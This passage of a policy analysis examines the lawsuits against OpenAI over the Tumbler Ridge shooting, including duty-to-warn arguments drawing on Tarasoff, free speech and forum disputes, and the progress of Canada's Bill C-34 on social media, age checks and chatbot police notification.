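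The province had been preparing to sue OpenAI since at least July, when Sharma said it had hired lawyers in British Columbia and California (Weichel, 2026, *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy, attorney general says*). It sued in California on 21 September. Sharma said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The local school district also sued, and by mid-November there were 41 suits.

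The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, Canadian Press, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). That is possible, but the argument is awkward for the province because it runs the mental health system that had treated Van Rootselaar, and the RCMP polices Tumbler Ridge under contract to it. OpenAI's lawyers can ask why institutions that already knew about the fire and the guns would have acted differently after one more call. Kyla Lee, a lawyer who examined the province's plans in July, called its legal theory new and the obstacles real (*British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*).

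### Did OpenAI owe a duty to warn?

In California, as in Canada, people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. Courts make exceptions for certain relationships, and the plaintiffs need an exception that covers the relationship between a chatbot company and its user.

Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argued in a filing on 29 October that ChatGPT had played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). He relied on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In that case, a patient at a university clinic told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. Campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The Supreme Court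 of California held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous has a duty to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

On 18 November, OpenAI moved to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that neither it nor Altman nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but it may not be enough to get the suits dismissed, because California's courts have found duties in other relationships since 1976. In 2018, for example, the state's highest court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. Those students had a relationship with the university they sued, but most of the people Van Rootselaar shot were connected to OpenAI only through her use of its product.

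Stacey could also lose even if the court accepts the comparison with *Tarasoff*. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. If OpenAI has a therapist's duty, it can claim the same limit. The accounts of the June 2025 conversations that came out in February described gun violence but named no target. But according to Bond, the plaintiffs say OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people", and McIntyre reports their claim that two reviewers recommended contacting Canadian authorities. If the messages point to the school or to particular people, the comparison with *Tarasoff* becomes much stronger.

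The plaintiffs' better argument is that OpenAI's staff had read the messages and discussed calling the police, which puts the company in a different position from one that never reviewed them. But a court that relied on this knowledge would have to be careful, because its ruling could lead other companies to decide that it is safer not to review users' messages.

### Free speech and the choice of country

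OpenAI's motion also relies on the US constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech. The company argues that conversations with chatbots deserve the same protection as books and video games. In April, MLex reporter Miller (2026) had predicted in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* that the cases could let American courts settle that question.

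The free speech argument is most useful against the claims about what ChatGPT wrote. It is less useful against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, which concerns what the company did after its staff read the messages. A judge could therefore accept that a chatbot's answers are protected speech and still let the duty-to-warn claim go to trial, or reject the free speech argument and still dismiss that claim because OpenAI had no duty to warn.

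Before that, the judge may have to decide whether the cases belong in California at all. In a motion reported on 2 September, OpenAI argued that they should go to British Columbia, where the police, doctors, school officials and much of the evidence about causation are. A California court could not compel those witnesses to appear, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). OpenAI also filed dozens of motions to dismiss that month, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026).

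The individual plaintiffs replied on 5 November that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. Both sides have a point, because the evidence about OpenAI's decision is mostly in California, while the evidence about what a call to police would have changed is mostly in British Columbia. The location could also affect compensation. British Columbia's wrongful death rules mainly compensate families for financial losses, and the plaintiffs say some of them could recover little more than funeral costs there.

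In November OpenAI's lawyers were also trying to block the release of thousands of messages between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT, McIntyre reported. Publishing the messages could inform the public debate more than an early ruling on the law would, because they may show how specific she was.

### What a ruling could settle

When ruling on a motion to dismiss, an American judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether the law would give them a remedy, so the ruling would not establish who at OpenAI made the decision. The disputed claim that executives overruled the safety team would be examined later, when the plaintiffs could demand internal documents and question staff under oath. A settlement could end the cases before then.

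If the judge finds that OpenAI may have owed a duty to warn, AI companies will have a strong reason to report more users, wherever those users live. But a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and a decision based on California law would not settle what Canadian negligence law requires. A court in British Columbia could decide that question for the first time, either in Edmonds's original suit there or in these cases if OpenAI's request to move them succeeds.

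Another American case may reach that point first. According to Bond, people had filed more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms before the September filings. Florida has also sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general is criminally investigating the company over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

A court could decide that OpenAI should have reported this account, given its messages and the reviewers' warnings, but in Canada only a legislature could require AI companies in advance to report violent threats. A court also could not set a threshold for every chatbot, decide which police force should receive reports, protect companies that report in good faith or pay for officers to follow up. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case showed the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves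 when the law could require them to report such threats.

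## Bill C-34 in Parliament, June to December 2026

By 5 December 2026, Bill C-34 had got further than Bill C-63 did. The House of Commons had approved it in principle, and the heritage committee had one day of public testimony left before it turned to amendments. But members and witnesses had mostly argued about a rule to keep children under 16 off social media, which has no bearing on when a chatbot company should call the police.

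### From first reading to committee

Miller introduced the bill on 10 June, at the House's 133rd sitting, according to the Parliament of Canada's official record, *Safe Social Media Act* (2026). Members did not debate it before their summer break, scheduled from 19 June to 21 September.

The Mother Jones report on Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT came out in the first week after the break. Solomon's office said he had not known about the specific conversations and that the report raised serious questions about how OpenAI responded to warning signs (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions*). On 29 September Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that fall. Karadeglija (2026) noted in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that he might have meant Bill C-34 or a separate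 bill. If he meant C-34, the government already had to hold that debate, and the bill might not cover the kind of coaching the magazine described.

The House debated the bill on three days in the last week of October. One of them was 29 October, the date of House of Commons of Canada's *Debates (Hansard) No. 158* (2026). By 5 November the bill was before the heritage committee, which had agreed to hold at least 16 hours of hearings starting in the week of 16 November, according to Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*

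Bill C-34 waited longer for its first day of debate than Bill C-63 had, but then moved much faster. One reason is that the Liberals, who were short of a majority in October 2025, now have one. That makes it much harder for the opposition to stop the bill, and opposition amendments will probably fail unless Miller supports them.

### The under-16 rule

The bill would bar people under 16 from having accounts on the social media services it covers. A service could later win an exemption by satisfying the new Digital Safety Commission that its digital safety plan protects children well enough.

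Liberal members described this rule differently. Kevin Lamoureux called it a ban. Brendan Hanley said Canada was avoiding "a rigid blanket ban" and would use "an earned exemption model". Michael Coteau told the House that just banning social media was "not going to work". These descriptions are mostly compatible, because a ban with exemptions is still a ban for any service that has not earned one. But Geist pointed out that the bill contains no criteria or timeline for exemptions, and that the Commission that would grant them does not exist yet.

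Conservative members made the same point. Jacob Mantle said millions of Canadians would have to prove their age immediately to use platforms that might later become exempt. Tamara Kronis said the bill set no expiry date for restrictions the government called temporary.

Adults would have to go through the checks too, because a platform cannot identify 15-year-olds without checking everyone. Geist's *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), the text of his opening remarks to the committee on 1 December, describes two methods. A company can ask for identity documents, which thieves may later steal, or estimate age from a face scan. A scan cannot reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, so the company needs a margin for error. Geist told members that the British regulator expects the threshold for a further check to be above 18, and that many young adults would therefore have to show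 identification.

*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), a post on the Canadian media policy blog MediaPolicy.ca, predicts less disruption for most adults because platforms could judge their ages from their search and posting histories. Geist's figure of "potentially tens of millions" of people is consistent with this if it counts everyone a platform checks, most of whom would never have to produce a document. But a company that infers a user's age from years of posts is still examining personal information.

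Miller defended putting this job on the platforms "because they are the ones doing business", as he told The Logic in June. Ottawa was also exploring an optional, government-led age check. That might suit the public better, since The Wire Report covered a poll in November in which Canadians supported a social media ban for young people but did not want to give digital IDs to big technology companies.

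There is also some doubt that the rule would work. Matt Hatfield, OpenMedia's executive director, testified on 17 November. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC*, the group's account of his testimony, cites studies of Australia, where a similar ban has applied for a year. The studies found that 70% to 85% of under-16s were still on social media, so most children got round the ban or never lost access. This does not show that the ban had no effect, because an unknown number of children had no accounts before it started.

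The rule also faces a legal risk. France's Constitutional Council struck down the core of a similar law in August, partly because it gave parents no say, and Geist told the committee that the Canadian rule leaves parents out as well. The French decision does not bind Canadian judges, who would apply the Charter. CTV News reported that the government says the ban is consistent with the Charter.

Geist recommended removing the ban, writing safety standards into the Act, and restricting younger users' access only on platforms that fail to meet them. OpenMedia also wanted the age limits removed, and said the government's own expert panel had never recommended them. Laidlaw, who sat on that panel, proposed only delaying the ban until the Commission could review safety plans and grant exemptions. A delay would not answer the constitutional objection, but it would spare many people an age check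 that later turned out to be unnecessary, and the government could accept it without giving up its best-known promise.

Others thought the bill did too little for children. The Canadian Bar Association's *The Safe Social Media Act falls short on kids’ online safety* calls for amendments to protect children's distinct rights. Aany Vital Ramos, a 17-year-old student, told Griffin (2026), in *‘Waiting too long’*, that many young people use gaming platforms such as Roblox and Discord and want protection there too.

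In June, Miller said he had deliberately left gaming platforms out of the bill because social media was not those platforms' focus and covering them would intrude on private messaging. By December he was considering an amendment to include them, according to *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms* (Collins, 2026). This is the only proposed expansion with a link to Tumbler Ridge, since Van Rootselaar and Bryant talked on Discord. But it probably would not have exposed their conversations unless the government also narrowed the bill's exemption for private messages.

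### Hatred and the risk of censorship

Conservative members questioned Miller about censorship when he appeared before the committee on 1 December. He told reporters afterwards that he was open to "reasonable" amendments but that the government had considered freedom of expression when it drafted the bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Government open to amending digital safety bill*).

Much of this argument is about the definition of hatred. According to MediaPolicy.ca, the bill uses a civil-law standard, which covers content that foments "vilification and detestation". The Conservatives want the stricter criminal standard, under which the hatred must be "intense and extreme". The government can reply that nobody would go to jail under Bill C-34, so it does not need a criminal standard. The bill would not require companies to remove hateful posts either. A company would have to say in its safety plan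 how it deals with them, and it might simply stop recommending them to other users. Owen, another member of the expert panel, asked Conservative members whether he had "a Charter right to receive amplified information".

His question is a good reply to anyone who thinks that ranking a post lower is the same as banning it, but it doesn't address what companies might do to protect themselves. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association has warned that platforms keen to avoid fines could suppress lawful but controversial expression, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. Companies have a reason to delete too much, since doing so loses them only a few users and could spare them a large fine.

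To address this, OpenMedia asked the committee to make companies assess how their safety measures affect users' privacy and expression, and to make the Commission explain in writing how it weighed those effects when it reviews plans, gives orders or publishes guidance. This would be especially useful for chatbots, because the chatbot sections lack the protection for expression that the social media sections have, and the Commission's guidance would include advice on when to notify police.

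### The regulator and the decisions left to it

By Geist's count, the bill leaves 19 key decisions to the cabinet and 31 to the Commission. These decisions include which platforms the bill covers, which age checks are good enough and what a platform must do to earn an exemption. *Government of Canada Introduces the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), by the law firm Fasken, had also pointed out that many important operational details were still open.

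One member of Parliament defended this by saying that a bill settling every issue would run to 1,500 pages. Geist found that implausible, and it seems exaggerated. Some details, such as approved methods of checking age, change too quickly to put in an Act, but others would take only a sentence. For example, Parliament could set the number of users above which a chatbot is covered and let the cabinet adjust it later. Laidlaw's other amendment, which is also short, would require safety plans to deal with addictive design, recommendation systems, content moderation and "interactive safeguards", so that companies would know what to address before they wrote their first plans.

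Because the bill left so much to the Commission, members also argued over who would control it. In October, the Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois called for transparency about the regulator, The Wire Report found. OpenMedia told the committee that the bill would give the Commission less protection from government influence than the Privacy Commissioner has under existing law. It also said the Commission would have less financial independence than the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone companies. OpenMedia wanted members from all parties to vet the nominees, a parliamentary committee to review the most important regulations, and the Commission to be barred from acting until it had a full quorum.

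The case for independence is stronger for police notification than for most of the Commission's work, because the Commission would advise companies on when to give private conversations to the RCMP. The RCMP answers to a minister in the same cabinet that appoints the commissioners. But with a quorum rule, companies would wait longer for that advice if the cabinet were slow to fill the seats.

### Chatbots and police notification

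Miller told the committee that "this type of hate" had real-world consequences, including suicide, self-harm and "people taking it out on others", as in Tumbler Ridge. He added that it would be a serious problem for society if platforms could not meet a "minimum basic standard". But no rule on hateful posts would have affected OpenAI's decision not to call the police.

The main public arguments for and against the bill were also about other subjects. In his summary of the October debate, Geist singled out the under-16 ban, age verification and the decisions left to regulations. He spoke to the committee about the ban, the regulations and hatred. OpenMedia's three requests concerned the Commission's independence, users' rights and the age limits. MediaPolicy.ca called the ban the headline issue and expected hatred to be the other big subject when the committee reached amendments.

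None of those requests, and none of the amendments Laidlaw is known to have proposed, would have required a company to report a threat to police. These were only some of the witnesses, so another witness or a member may have asked for mandatory reporting. Laidlaw and Owen had both joined the debate over reporting thresholds after the shooting, and both testified this autumn, but the advice that drew notice was about age checks, addictive design and amplified posts.

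AI safety advocates focused on chatbots, but the June comments from Tessari L'Allié and Leyton-Brown in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) were not about the police. British Columbia's government, which has no vote in the House of Commons, was still the most prominent supporter of a binding threshold.

The chatbot sections have probably received little attention because they are less controversial than the under-16 rule, which would affect nearly every family in the country. Members with limited time tend to spend it on what they disagree about. As a result, the part of the bill closest to the Tumbler Ridge case could pass almost unexamined, including its lack of any provision for cases that a company considered but did not report.

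The committee could still deal with some of this in the new year. The bill already makes companies disclose how many cases they sent to police, so a requirement to disclose how many their reviewers rejected would fit easily. Mandatory reporting would be more contentious procedurally. The House approved a bill that offers companies guidelines, and opponents could argue that a binding duty goes beyond what members voted for. OpenAI's view on both proposals would be useful, since Altman agreed in March to help develop recommendations for mandatory reporting.

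Members may also move the subject to a separate House committee on AI, which they were considering creating at the start of December, according to The Wire Report. That committee could study police notification properly, but it could also give the heritage committee a reason not to study it.

### Whether the government has bundled too much again

Critics blamed the failure of Bill C-63 largely on the government's decision to combine platform rules with hate crime provisions. Bill C-34 does not combine the two. Parliament dealt with the criminal law on hatred in a separate bill, C-9, which has received royal assent.

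But the bill's combination of measures is new. On the day the bill was introduced, OpenMedia wrote in *The Safe Social Media Act needs major fixes* (2026) that it repeated much of Part 1 of C-63 but went well beyond it, and could reach cloud storage, gaming and message boards. OpenMedia called the bill a mix of "overdue measures and serious missteps". Geist titled his post about the bill *Everything All At Once*.

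The government presents the bill's subjects as parts of one problem. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* describes growing risks to people online, especially children, and lists new technologies such as AI alongside cyberbullying and child sexual exploitation. It reports that one in four people aged 12 to 17 have experienced cyberbullying. Grouping the subjects together is a decent argument for having one regulator, because social media and chatbot companies would write similar safety plans, some companies run both kinds of service, and Canada has few people with experience of regulating either. It is a weaker argument for including an account ban, because the Commission could do its other work without one.

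The ban would also be harder to remove than the hate provisions of C-63. Those provisions were in separate parts that amended other laws, so the minister could have dropped them without changing the platform rules. In C-34, exemption from the ban is the incentive for a good safety plan, so removing the ban would require another incentive, as Geist proposed.

Putting the AI and social media rules in one bill is unlikely to stop it from passing while the Liberals have a majority and the session continues, but it is more likely to reduce scrutiny of the AI rules. In the spring, officials had feared that arguments about AI would delay the social media rules. Instead, an argument about social media crowded out discussion of AI.

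### From passage to enforcement

After the committee finishes its amendments, the bill must go through report stage and third reading in the Commons, then every stage in the Senate. Senator Julie Miville-Dechêne, who has campaigned to keep children away from online pornography, asked on 11 June how long Canadians would have to wait for the under-16 measure, according to the Senate of Canada's *Protecting Youth from Exposure to Online Pornography* (2026). Senators who share her concern may want to pass the bill quickly, but they could also send it back with changes.

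The steps after royal assent would take longer. The cabinet would have to appoint the commissioners and set the minimum number of users for chatbots. The Commission would have to hire staff, write regulations and consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner on the police guidelines. Collins reported that the November budget put the regulator's cost at $176 million over five years, which is about $35 million a year.

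Mantle told the House that, by the government's estimates, appointing the regulator and having it issue rules, orders or guidance would probably take 12 to 18 months, "or more". If the bill receives royal assent in June 2027 and the work starts at once, the first guidelines on calling the police would arrive between June and December 2028, more than two years after the shooting. The first safety plans, in which companies would have to explain their thresholds, could come later still, because the Commission must first set the period they cover.

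The cabinet might be able to bring the crisis intervention duty into force sooner, because that duty is in the bill itself. It would first have to settle which chatbots the law covers. Until the Commission was running, though, it could not inspect or fine a company that ignored the duty.
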